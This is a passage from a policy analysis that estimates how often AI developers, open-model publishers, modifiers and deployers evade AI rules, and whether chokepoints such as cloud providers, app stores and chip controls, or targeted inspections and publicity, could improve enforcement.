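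| Frontier developer with a $10bn turnover that breaks the EU's rules | $5m | $300m | 1.7% |
| European firm with €1m in assets that ignores the high-risk rules | €400,000 | €1m | 40% |

No study of the New York City law appears to give a typical price for an audit, so the $20,000 is a guess. The detection probability needed would be 0.9% if an audit cost $5,000 and 9.1% if it cost $50,000. But the price of the audit may be the smaller part of what an employer saves by not complying. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If publishing a bad result added a 10% chance of a $1 million lawsuit, an employer would save an expected $120,000 by not complying, and the probability needed would rise to 22%.

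California's $1 million fine cannot on its own deter a breach that saves $2 million, even if detection is certain. The $2 million is a guess. The Future Society estimates that complying with the EU's rules would cost $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. If complying with California's rules cost the same, a 7% chance of detection would be enough to offset the saving at the low end, but even certain detection would not be enough at the high end. Other losses probably matter more to a large company. If being caught also cost it $9 million in legal fees and lost business, a 20% chance of detection would offset a $2 million saving.

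The EU's fine looks large because the table uses the maximum, which enforcers of other laws seldom impose. Stansbury found that 13% of the underpaying employers that Britain's tax authority caught in the two years to March 2019 paid the full penalty of twice the unpaid wages. The average penalty was 39% of that maximum. If AI enforcers were equally lenient, the probability needed would be 4.3% for the frontier developer in Europe and 9.4% for the New York City employer.

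The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). This can cost a company more than the fine. A company that earned a fifth of its $10 billion turnover in Europe would lose about $167 million for each month it could not sell there.

The estimate for the small European firm needs the most correction, because it uses the Center for Data Innovation's disputed compliance cost of €400,000. CEPS's higher estimate for setting up a quality management system is €330,000, which lowers the probability of detection needed to deter evasion to 33%. Its estimate for yearly maintenance is €71,400, which lowers it to 7%. But these percentages assume that a firm caught breaking the rules loses everything it owns, €1 million. The maximum fine for a small firm is 3% of turnover, so it would reach €1 million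 only if turnover exceeded €33 million. A firm with a turnover of €5 million risks a fine of €150,000, which is less than the cost of setting up the system. Detection could deter it in the first year only if it also stood to lose its product or its customers.

### The odds that firms actually face

Frontier developers face the best-staffed enforcer, the AI Office. Mätzler reports that it has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. Nobody knows how often it would recognise a breach. Darapaneni and colleagues give a formula for the chance that audits find a fault. If an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in those it checks, it has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in a year and a 69% chance over three years. If the auditor spotted only one fault in 17, as New York City's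 reviewers did, the yearly chance would be 2.4%.

The AI Office's staff are specialists, so its success rate should be closer to 80% than to one in 17. Even a 2.4% chance of being fined is above the 1.7% needed to deter a developer facing the maximum fine, but not the 4.3% needed if the Office were as lenient as Britain's tax authority. Most frontier developers therefore have a financial reason to obey the European rules, provided they expect the Office to impose fines, which it does not appear to have done yet.

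The difficulty with publishers of open weights is collecting the fine. Anyone can see that a published model lacks its required documents, so detection is close to certain. But a company with no staff, assets or paying customers in Europe loses almost nothing when the AI Office catches it, so complying would cost it more than evading even if detection were certain. A publisher that has European business faces much the same odds as a frontier developer.

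Many people modify open models, and most of them have little money. If complying would cost a modifier €5,000 and the modifier owned €50,000, deterring evasion would take a 10% chance of detection, which is twenty times the 0.5% yearly chance of scrutiny estimated earlier.

Deployers are in a similar position. Under the earlier estimate for New York City's hiring law, each offender had about a 0.1% chance of being caught in a year, compared with the 3.7% needed. Even if reviewers had recognised every violation, the city would have had to review more than twice as many firms to close the gap.

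### One duty that outsiders have measured

The best evidence on developers concerns a single document, the summary of training content that providers of new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish since 2 August 2025. Providers must use a form that the AI Office designed, and those with older models have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report looking for developers' public summaries of training content in January 2026, using search engines and checking model pages, technical reports and the companies' legal pages. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They did find four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also found a Microsoft document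 that resembled one.

The large providers knew about the rule, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what it required. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* suggests that the providers were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet penalise them.

Providers published more summaries once the Commission's powers began. On 7 August 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 and judged that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 found and 46 missing. All six large providers have now published at least one. They may simply have needed time to write them, but the timing suggests that the prospect of a fine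 prompted them to publish.

The missing share, 37%, is high for a duty so easy to check. Three frontier developers account for more than half of the missing summaries: Google for 14, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. Across those three companies plus Meta and xAI, about half of the models the lab lists have no summary. Each of the five has published at least one summary, so their noncompliance rate is 0% if one per company is enough and about 50% if every listed model needs one.

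Some of the 46 models may not need their own summary. Google covers whole families of models with one document, and OpenAI may regard two versions of GPT-5.6 as one model. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. It may also be too short, because it includes no Chinese models.

A published summary can still break the rule by saying too little. The lab graded 64 summaries and gave 27 of them a D or an F for usefulness, mostly because they were vague about where the data came from. When the lab reviewed the first summaries in August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Counting every D or F as a breach would be too harsh, because Blankvoort and colleagues' method marks a provider down for leaving optional fields empty. It would raise the non-compliance rate from 37% to 66%. Small European providers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI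 Initiative got the best grades, so a small staff does not prevent a developer that wants to be open from complying well.

### A range for each group

The rates below are judgments of the share of organisations in each group that, in a given year, seriously break a rule that applies to them. The evidence for these rates gets weaker from the first row to the third.

| Group | Low | Central | High |
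|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Open-weights publishers | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| People who modify open models | 55% | 90% | 98% |
| Deployers | 20% | 60% | 90% |

There are about ten frontier developers, so one established breach in a year would be a rate of about 10%. No court or regulator appears to have established one in 2026, although campaigners accuse OpenAI of breaking California's frontier law and California is suing the company under older laws. The central figure is halfway between the rates for no breach and one breach. The high figure comes from counting every missing training summary as a serious breach.

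The Chinese companies behind most of the strongest open models are a rough guide to evasion among open-weights publishers. Among Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, the lab found a training summary only for DeepSeek. The other three are on neither of its lists. If all three owe a summary, 75% of this small group are breaking the rule. The central figure of 40% is based on the assumption that half of all publishers are out of reach of European fines and break the rules 75% of the time, while the other half break them 5% of the time, like frontier developers. The low figure is based on only one publisher in seven being out of reach.

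The figure for modifiers is nearly a guess. Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the customary page describing a model and its training. Someone who has not written even that is unlikely to file a safety assessment, so the low estimate is 55%. The central estimate of 90% reflects the tiny chance of scrutiny and the many hobbyists who would never hear of the rule. The estimates apply only to modifiers with a legal duty, which few now have.

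The evidence for estimating evasion is best for deployers. About a fifth of low-wage workers in the United States and Britain are underpaid, and this is the low estimate. Inspectors found breaches at 40% of randomly chosen fast-food outlets. Students' checks of employers under New York City's hiring law imply 77% non-compliance if the law covers a fifth of those employers and 91% if it covers half. The central estimate of 60% is roughly midway between 40% and 77%.

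The rate could be much lower than 60% if employers are right about who the law covers. *Null Compliance* reports that 26 employers replied when contacted. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied an audit, and one said it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city. By their own account, none was breaking the law. But employers that were breaking it had little reason to reply, and another employer had withdrawn a published audit that showed ratios below 0.8.

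### The weights decide the answer

One way to calculate an overall evasion rate is to weight each group by its share of the risk that the rules are meant to reduce. Someone who worries mainly about the most capable models, for instance that they could help make weapons or escape their developers' control, might assign 80% of the risk to frontier developers, 10% to open-weights publishers, and 5% each to modifiers and deployers. At the central rates, frontier developers then contribute 4 percentage points, publishers 4, modifiers 4.5, and deployers 3, for an overall rate of 15.5%.

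Someone who expects open models to match today's best closed ones within six months might instead choose 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, which gives 36.5%. A third person, who worries mostly about unfair hiring and lending, might put 80% of the risk with deployers.

| Weights (frontier developers / publishers / modifiers / deployers) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 5 / 5 | 6% | 15.5% | 57% |
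| 40 / 30 / 15 / 15 | 16% | 36.5% | 71% |
| 5 / 5 / 10 / 80 | 22% | 59% | 88% |
| Every organisation counts the same | 22% | 62% | 91% |

The last row uses three million deployers and 200,000 modifiers, and leaves out the other two groups because they are too small to affect the result, which is about 60%. If all ten frontier developers stopped testing their models, the figure would not change, although most people would consider the rules a failure.

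The four rows in each column are based on the same behaviour. So someone who expects most AI regulation to be ignored and someone who expects firms to mostly obey it may agree about how every company will behave and disagree only about which companies matter.

The weighted figures also depend on the doubtful assumption that offenders are as risky as the rest of their group. The publishers hardest to fine also make many of the strongest open models. Suppose the 40% of publishers that break the rules accounted for 75% of that group's risk. Under the 40/30/15/15 weights, the total would rise from 36.5% to 47%. Deployers that break the rules may be less risky than the rest of their group, because large employers assess more job applicants and have more lawyers to help them comply. If these offenders accounted for only 20% of deployers' risk, the total would fall from 36.5% to 30.5%.

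### The inputs that matter most

Under the 80/10/5/5 weights, the rate for frontier developers affects the total far more than the other rates do. Moving it from its low to its high value, with the others at their central values, changes the total by 39 points. Doing the same for each of the other three groups changes it by less than 12 points combined. Whether a missing training summary counts as a serious breach therefore affects the total more than any assumption about the hundreds of thousands of modifiers.

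Under the 40/30/15/15 weights, open-weights publishers matter almost as much as frontier developers, with 18 points against 20. The share of publishers beyond the reach of fines is uncertain. If that share fell from a half to a quarter, the group's evasion rate would fall from 40% to 22.5% and the total from 36.5% to about 31%.

Some uncertain inputs hardly affect the result. Doubling the assumed price of a New York City audit raises the detection probability needed to make compliance worthwhile from 3.7% to 7.3%, but the actual probability is so far below both that an employer's decision would not change. Changing the assumed assets and costs of modifiers also makes little difference. Precise compliance costs matter mainly for small European firms, some of which would find compliance worthwhile at €71,400 a year but not at €330,000.

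### How wage violations could mislead

The evasion rates for deployers rely on a comparison with wage law, which could make them too low. Victims notice underpayment more easily than they notice hiring software, so they are more likely to complain. Competition for staff also makes many employers pay more than the minimum wage, but nothing similar pushes them to commission an audit.

Evasion rates estimated from wage law could also be too high for AI rules. Employers gain from underpayment every hour, while many AI duties cost little after the first year. Penalties under AI rules are also far larger relative to the savings. A typical American employer pays about $1.20 per dollar underpaid when caught, but an employer in New York City could owe $27 for each dollar it saved by skipping an audit. Removing the profit from evasion therefore takes an 83% chance of detection for underpayment but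 only 3.7% for the audit.

These differences partly cancel out. In American fast food, the chance of being caught is about a sixtieth of what deterrence would require. Under the New York City hiring law, it is about a fortieth, if 1,000 employers are breaking that law. Inspectors give employers little financial reason to comply in either case, yet 60% of the fast-food outlets did. Habit, conscience, lawsuits and the labour market must account for most of that compliance. It is unknown how far the same forces would make an employer publish a bias audit.

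The AI figures also don't account for the difficulty of collecting penalties. Stansbury reports that American authorities could expect to collect only 61% of the wage fines they assessed between 1998 and 2008. A survey of British workers who had won unpaid wages at a tribunal found that 44% had received nothing. A regulator enforcing AI rules should have no trouble collecting from a company with a turnover of $10 billion, but might struggle to collect from a start-up.

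### Data that would replace the guesses

Most of these guesses need no new theory, only someone with the authority or patience to collect the data.

| Guess | Data that would replace it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| An audit costs $20,000 | Invoices from employers that have published one | New York City, or a survey of auditors |
| 60% of deployers break the rules | Checks on randomly chosen employers, including whether the law covers them | New York City, with power to demand documents |
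| 5% of frontier developers break the rules | Results of the AI Office's requests for information, without company names | AI Office |
| 40% of open-weights publishers break the rules | Search for the required documents for the 100 most downloaded open models | Any researcher |
| 90% of modifiers break the rules | Random sample of uploads, tested for weakened safeguards | Hugging Face or a university |
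| Risk shares | Incident reports sorted by who made, altered and used the model | Regulators that receive the reports |

Even a small random sample of employers would help a great deal. If the city checked 200 employers, the law covered 40 of them, and 60% of those 40 were breaking it, the estimate would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points. That would rule out both the low and the high figure for deployers in New York City. The checks would have to include employers that say the law does not apply to them, since most of the replies to the researchers' letter came from such employers.

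Searching for open models' documents would take even less work, because the AI Accountability Lab has already developed a method for one of the documents. Someone would need to add the missing Chinese companies and establish which models are old enough to have until 2027 to comply. The AI Office has better information than any outsider, since it has asked more than 30 companies about their compliance, but companies might answer less openly if they expected it to publish the results.

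The risk shares are the hardest to replace. Incident reports can show which groups cause ordinary harms, such as discrimination or fraud, but not which would cause a catastrophe that has never happened. The weights for that part of the risk will remain a matter of judgment. Anyone who gives a single figure for evasion of AI rules should state the weights used.

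## Can rules be enforced at points that most users must pass through?

Deployers and people who modify open models have the highest estimated rates of non-compliance, and inspectors could visit only a tiny share of either group. But most of them depend on a few large companies for computing power, downloads or customers. A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that a few identifiable firms control and most users must pass through. Legislators can require those firms to turn away anyone who hasn't complied.

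Suppose 10,000 sellers must register and inspectors can check 100 of them a year. An unregistered seller then has a 1% chance of detection. Now suppose 9,500 of the sellers reach their customers through three platforms, which must refuse anyone without a registration number. The inspectors can watch the three platforms and spend the rest of their time on the other 500 sellers, which raises each one's chance of detection to nearly 20%.

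### Embargoed clothes

America's 1938 Fair Labor Standards Act allows the Department of Labor to embargo "hot goods", which are goods made by illegally underpaid workers. The department ignored this power for decades. *Lean Retailing and Supply Chain Restructuring* (Weil, 2006) explains why it became useful in the 1990s. Clothing brands usually pay small contractors to do the sewing, and those contractors compete fiercely on price. A fine on one contractor hardly affects the brand. But retailers had begun to restock every week, and a brand that delivered late could pay penalties or lose the order. An embargo could therefore quickly cost a brand more than the contractor's fine.

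From 1996, the department released embargoed goods only if the brand agreed to monitor all its contractors. The department's model agreement included unannounced visits at least every 90 days, checks of payrolls and time cards, and private interviews with workers.

Government investigators then inspected randomly chosen contractors in Los Angeles and New York. In Los Angeles, Weil compared contractors under strict monitoring, where every customer checked payrolls and made unannounced visits, with those under lighter monitoring. The strictly monitored contractors had 8.5 fewer minimum-wage violations per 100 workers in 1998 and 20.2 fewer in 2000. Light monitoring alone had no statistically significant effect.

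Brands were not assigned to contractors at random, so part of the difference may come from strict brands choosing better contractors. The investigators drew their samples from registration lists, which leave out unregistered sewing shops. Even with monitoring, random inspections found violations at 85% of garment workplaces.

The department has hardly used its hot goods power outside the clothing industry. Stansbury found hot goods violations in 43% of cases in textiles, clothing and leather, which account for about 1.1% of all wage and hour violations, but in only 0.15% of cases elsewhere. One likely reason is that a restaurant or a care home has no shipment to hold up. A chatbot has no shipment either, so a regulator would need a company that can refuse to carry it.

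### Rentals without a registration number

New York City has long banned most rentals of whole homes for less than 30 days, but enforcers could not keep up with online listings. Local Law 18, passed in 2022, requires hosts to register. It also requires booking sites to check each registration electronically before they process a booking, a rule the city began enforcing in September 2023.

CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown* compares roughly 23,000 listings before enforcement with 3,500 registered hosts in June 2026. Airbnb's *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* reports that Airbnb's own listings fell by about 92%. Many hosts found lawful alternatives, so neither figure is a compliance rate. According to the newsletter article *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish*, 42% of listings switched to rentals of 30 days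 or more, and Airbnb activity in nearby Jersey City and Newark rose by 241%.

San Francisco provides better evidence of cause. In 2017 Airbnb agreed to help the city enforce its registration rule, and in January 2018 it removed almost 5,000 unregistered listings, nearly half the total. Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay (2024), in *How do Short-Term Rental Regulations Affect Market Outcomes*, compared properties there with properties in nearby cities. The chance that a San Francisco property was available in a given month fell by 20% to 27%, and nights booked fell by 22% to 31%. They conclude that the rule would probably have had little or no effect without Airbnb's cooperation.

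New York requires booking sites to check that a host is registered, but not to act if the host later changes the listing. AltexSoft's *NYC Says 600 Hosts Were Warned After Listings Turned Illegal* reports that, in a partial review, the city found hosts using 27% of approved listings illegally. The city sent about 600 warnings, and only a third of the hosts fixed the problem. Hosts can also register fraudulently. NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New York City Sues Landlord* describes a 2026 lawsuit over about 1,400 illegal rentals, in which the city alleges that the landlord and his associates used false documents to register as resident hosts.

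Other hosts avoided the big booking sites. One landlord allegedly built his own site after the major ones rejected his listings, according to the NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New York City Files Multi-Million-Dollar Lawsuit to Hold Landlord Accountable*. Kiki Club, an invitation-only service, handled nearly 400 bookings without checking registrations and paid more than $152,000 to settle, the NYC Office of Special Enforcement reports.

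A site that skips the check owes $1,500 or three times its revenue from the booking, whichever is lower. Under the deterrence condition, a site facing a penalty of three times its revenue profits from illegal bookings unless it expects at least a one in three chance of detection. A chance that high is plausible for a large public site, where inspectors can look up listings themselves, but much less so for an invitation-only one.

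These gaps are small enough for inspectors to deal with. If 27% of the 3,500 registered hosts broke the rules, the city would have about 950 offenders to pursue, and it knows their names and addresses. The director of the NYC Office of Special Enforcement says in the office's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host* that the law has cut the problem to a size that "can be handled with direct enforcement".

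Platforms cooperate less readily if they have little to lose. In June 2026 Chicago sued Airbnb, alleging that it chose not to block unlawful rentals (Whalen 2026, *Chicago sues Airbnb and host who allegedly violated short-term rental ordinance*). The city wants Airbnb to surrender its profits from those rentals. That alone would leave the company no worse off than if it had obeyed the law, as when an employer only has to repay the wages it withheld. Chicago's registration rule had cut active Airbnb listings by 16.4% over two years (Jin, Wagman and Zhong 2024, *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*). But the rule also allows more kinds of rental than New York's, so weaker policing may not explain why its effect was smaller.

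### Possible chokepoints for AI

Six kinds of company or buyer could check AI developers, sellers or users in a similar way.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | What it could check | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, a few other designers, and the manufacturer TSMC | Buyer and destination | Frontier developers, cloud companies | Anyone who rents chips or needs few |
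| Cloud providers | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Customer's identity, amount of computing | Most developers of large models | Owners of their own hardware, users of foreign clouds |
| Model-hosting sites | Hugging Face and a few others | Required documents, advertised purpose | Open-weights publishers and modifiers | File-sharing, copies already downloaded |
| App stores | Apple and Google; phone makers in China | Registration number | Sellers of consumer apps | Websites, companies' internal software |
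| Payment firms | Card networks and large processors | Seller's legal identity | Sellers who charge users | Free services, payments in cryptocurrency |
| Large buyers | Governments, banks, hospitals | Audits and documents, by contract | Their suppliers | Sellers to consumers and small firms |

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the AI chip design market and that TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips. Cloud providers are also well placed to enforce rules because they already measure each customer's computing use for billing and can cut a customer off immediately.

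A cloud provider could hardly overlook a training run that crosses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If each Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would occupy 30,000 chips for more than three months. A provider would have far more trouble spotting a breach by someone who modifies a model using less than 1% of the computing that trained it, or by an employer who runs scoring software, because both look like ordinary customers.

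The United States has not settled what cloud companies must check. A 2021 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers, and a 2023 order added reporting on AI. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the identity checks as "in flux". In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers and their customers report on frontier AI development, including safety tests.

A hosting site could refuse uploads that lack a required document, much as booking sites refuse hosts without a registration. This would be an easy way to reach people who modify models and have never heard of the rule. But the site could not easily tell whether the document was accurate, or whether an upload was a renamed copy of a banned model.

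App stores in China have gone furthest in enforcing rules at such points. During the Cyberspace Administration's 2026 campaign, Huawei's app store added a special check of AI filings and content labels, according to Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). By September, the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their vetting of developers and begun to recheck apps already on sale, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Rechecking could close the gap New York left by asking booking sites to check only the registration.

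Both reports rely on the regulator's account, and neither gives the number of apps the stores refused or the number that came back under another name. The stores could check filings only because China has a register of them. Apple and Google could not do the same for New York City's hiring law, which requires no registration.

A payment firm that verifies its customers' identities could recognise a seller who reopens a banned service under a new name, because the seller still needs somewhere to receive money. But many AI services are free, and payment firms can't judge whether an AI product obeys the law, so the regulator would need to send them a list of offenders.

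Governments are large enough buyers to influence what suppliers offer everyone else. But a seller who doesn't want a government contract can ignore its conditions, so a buyer is a chokepoint only in markets it dominates.

For New York City's hiring law, the best chokepoint may be the companies that sell the scoring software, because they know which employers are their customers and the city doesn't. Legislators could require these companies to report their customers, just as booking services already have to send the city quarterly reports on some kinds of rental. An inspector would still have to establish how much weight each employer gives the score, but would know which employers to ask.

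### Smuggled chips

The strongest test so far is the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Few products have a narrower chokepoint, and the government can impose large penalties.

Estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved to China are rough. Two of the three estimates below are in H100-equivalents, which express the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia's H100s. CNAS (2025) gives the estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the latest estimate and also reports the one by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

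| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips in public allegations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by the volume each sells, which gave about 700,000.

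The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Most chips therefore went where the rules allowed, but the buyers the rules were meant to stop still obtained a large supply. They also paid more, since smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

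Nvidia loses control of its chips when it sells them, and they often pass through server makers, cloud companies and resellers before anyone uses them. Two alleged cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. In the larger one, police arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues in March 2026. They allegedly diverted servers in a $2.5 billion scheme, using false documents and dummy equipment to fool auditors, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. In the other, Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips held by Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, than Megaspeed had imported, and nobody has proved where the missing chips went.

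Smaller cases followed a similar pattern. In 2025 the company Hao Global agreed to a plea deal over 1,776 H100 chips believed to have reached China. In March 2026 American authorities arrested three people who had allegedly certified that an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not bound for China.

Penalties on established companies can be heavy. The Commerce Department's export bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over smuggled chip technology in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of this, for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. If the company made a 30% profit on those sales, or about $38 million, a fine of that size would deter such sales whenever the chance of detection exceeded 15%. A front company set up for one order doesn't have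 the assets to pay such a fine, although the people behind it risk prison.

More inspectors would help, but counting chips is slow. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of around 22 million H100-equivalents. If an inspector could check 1,000 a day, checking each one once a year would take about 100 full-time inspectors, not counting travel, and dummy servers might still fool them. Inspection is even harder in China. The United States now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 there after the chips pass through an American testing laboratory. But once the chips arrive, enforcement depends on audits in a country where American leverage is limited, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out.

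Chips could instead report their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring this for exported AI chips. In one design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

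A slow reply would not prove smuggling, since the network might be congested. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, but inspectors would then know which buyer to visit. The design works only if nobody can extract the key. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that controls built into chips could push buyers towards other suppliers.

Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Epoch AI notes that such rentals are generally legal, subject to sanctions and restrictions on use. Only the cloud provider is in a position to check who the customer is.

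### Conditions and costs

A chokepoint works best when a few firms control it and each has enough at stake to police its own customers. Clothing brands monitored their contractors because late deliveries cost them more than monitoring did. The largest AI cloud providers and app stores meet these conditions if fines grow with the number of unlawful customers they serve, but a flat fine of $1 million would give them little reason to turn anyone away.

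The check also has to be quick. Looking up a registration number takes a fraction of a second, while judging whether a hiring program is fair takes an auditor weeks. Chokepoints therefore work much better for duties to register, file or label than for limits on what a model may do. For duties that are harder to check, a gatekeeper can only confirm that an auditor or regulator has approved the product.

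Finally, users must have no easy way around these points. A new chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build, but smugglers still supplied perhaps a third of China's AI computing. A seller rejected by an app store can open a website the same day, though it may lose many customers. People who have downloaded an open model that runs on an ordinary computer can use it without passing through any point in the table.

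Chokepoints also hurt people who obey the law. In San Francisco, hosts with few listings lost 28% of their booked nights, although the city was mainly concerned about commercial operators, who lost 40%. Large platforms also make mistakes. If app stores wrongly refused 1% of 100,000 lawful AI apps, 1,000 sellers would lose their main route to customers.

Giving a few companies the power to exclude others is more worrying when they compete with the businesses they police. Google sells cloud computing and runs an app store while offering its own chatbot, so it could apply a vague safety rule more strictly to rivals. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that government officials with broad authority over cloud access could also abuse it by targeting companies that the ruling party dislikes, and that detailed monitoring could expose trade secrets.

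Gatekeepers also have an interest in weakening the rules they enforce. Airbnb has pressed New York to relax its restrictions on short-term rentals, and the city's administration refused in December 2026 (Chu 2026, *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push*). An AI regulator might find it harder to refuse a company that controls much of the market.

These risks would be smaller if the gatekeeper only checked whether a seller was on a public register, because the regulator rather than the company would decide who may sell. Sellers would also need time to correct mistakes and a right of appeal. In New York, 82% of the applicants the city refused had first received detailed instructions and at least 90 days to fix their applications.

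## How can a small inspectorate find more breaches than it can inspect for?

Chokepoints work well for enforcing duties to register or file, but judging whether a developer follows its own safety plan takes time and expertise. No regulator will have enough experts to visit every company. Economists have tested several ways to make a few inspectors more effective, mostly in workplace safety, pollution control and tax, where breaches are easier to measure than in AI.

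### Choosing whom to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. California picks some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the state could have picked but didn't. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The injury estimate is imprecise, ranging from 2.1% to 17.7%. The study found no detectable loss of jobs or sales at the inspected firms.

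The researchers did not have the list from which California drew its names, so they matched workplaces by industry and region instead. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates its evidence as moderate. A larger study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), supports the result. It examined a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random and found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

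An effect of that size hardly changes the national total if inspectors visit few workplaces. If they visited 1% of workplaces a year, never returned within five years, and cut injuries by 9% for five years at each, 5% of workplaces would have been visited in the past five years at any time, and national injuries would be about 0.45% lower. To achieve more, inspectors have to choose workplaces better or influence those they never visit.

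OSHA usually gives priority to workplaces with bad injury records. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) estimate in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to find the workplaces where an inspection would do the most good. Inspecting those with the highest predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. They estimate that better targeting would have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over a decade on the same budget.

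An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also supports choosing inspection targets carefully. Researchers and the state's pollution board randomly assigned 481 of 960 industrial plants to extra inspections (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Each was due one visit at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

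The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors used their own judgment, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit chosen by inspectors reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. That ratio comes from a simulation, but the small effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

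Even so, a regulator should keep some inspections random, because they reveal how common breaches are. Suppose European inspectors could make 7,500 checks a year, the number estimated earlier for American staffing levels, and a targeted check did as much good as three random ones. Making 1,000 of the checks at random would reduce the total benefit by about 9%, but inspectors would learn the rate of non-compliance to within about three percentage points. Random selection also makes it harder for officials to spare their friends.

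AI inspectors would at first have little information to help them decide where to inspect. Gujarat's inspectors knew their plants, and the American algorithms were trained on injury records from tens of thousands of workplaces. New York City has no list of the employers that use hiring software. It would have to start with random checks, and could then use the results to decide where to look next.

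### Press releases and warning letters

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about workplaces with penalties above a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cut-off as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. Johnson looked at what later inspections found at other workplaces nearby.

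After OSHA issued a press release about a company's violations, other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020). Slides by Johnson (2022) show that employers up to 50 km away improved too. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

The news improved workplaces where unions were strong but not where they were weak, and it improved them more in areas with healthy local newspapers. Johnson's explanation is that employers feared what their workers would do with the information.

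A city could announce its first large fine for unaudited hiring software in the same way. But rejected applicants have no union and seldom know each other, so employers would have less reason to fear their reaction. Publicity should work better against frontier developers, whose staff, customers and investors follow the news, though it would have little effect on the seller of an anonymous app. A regulator also needs a case to publicise, and New York City's reviewers found only one problem in two years.

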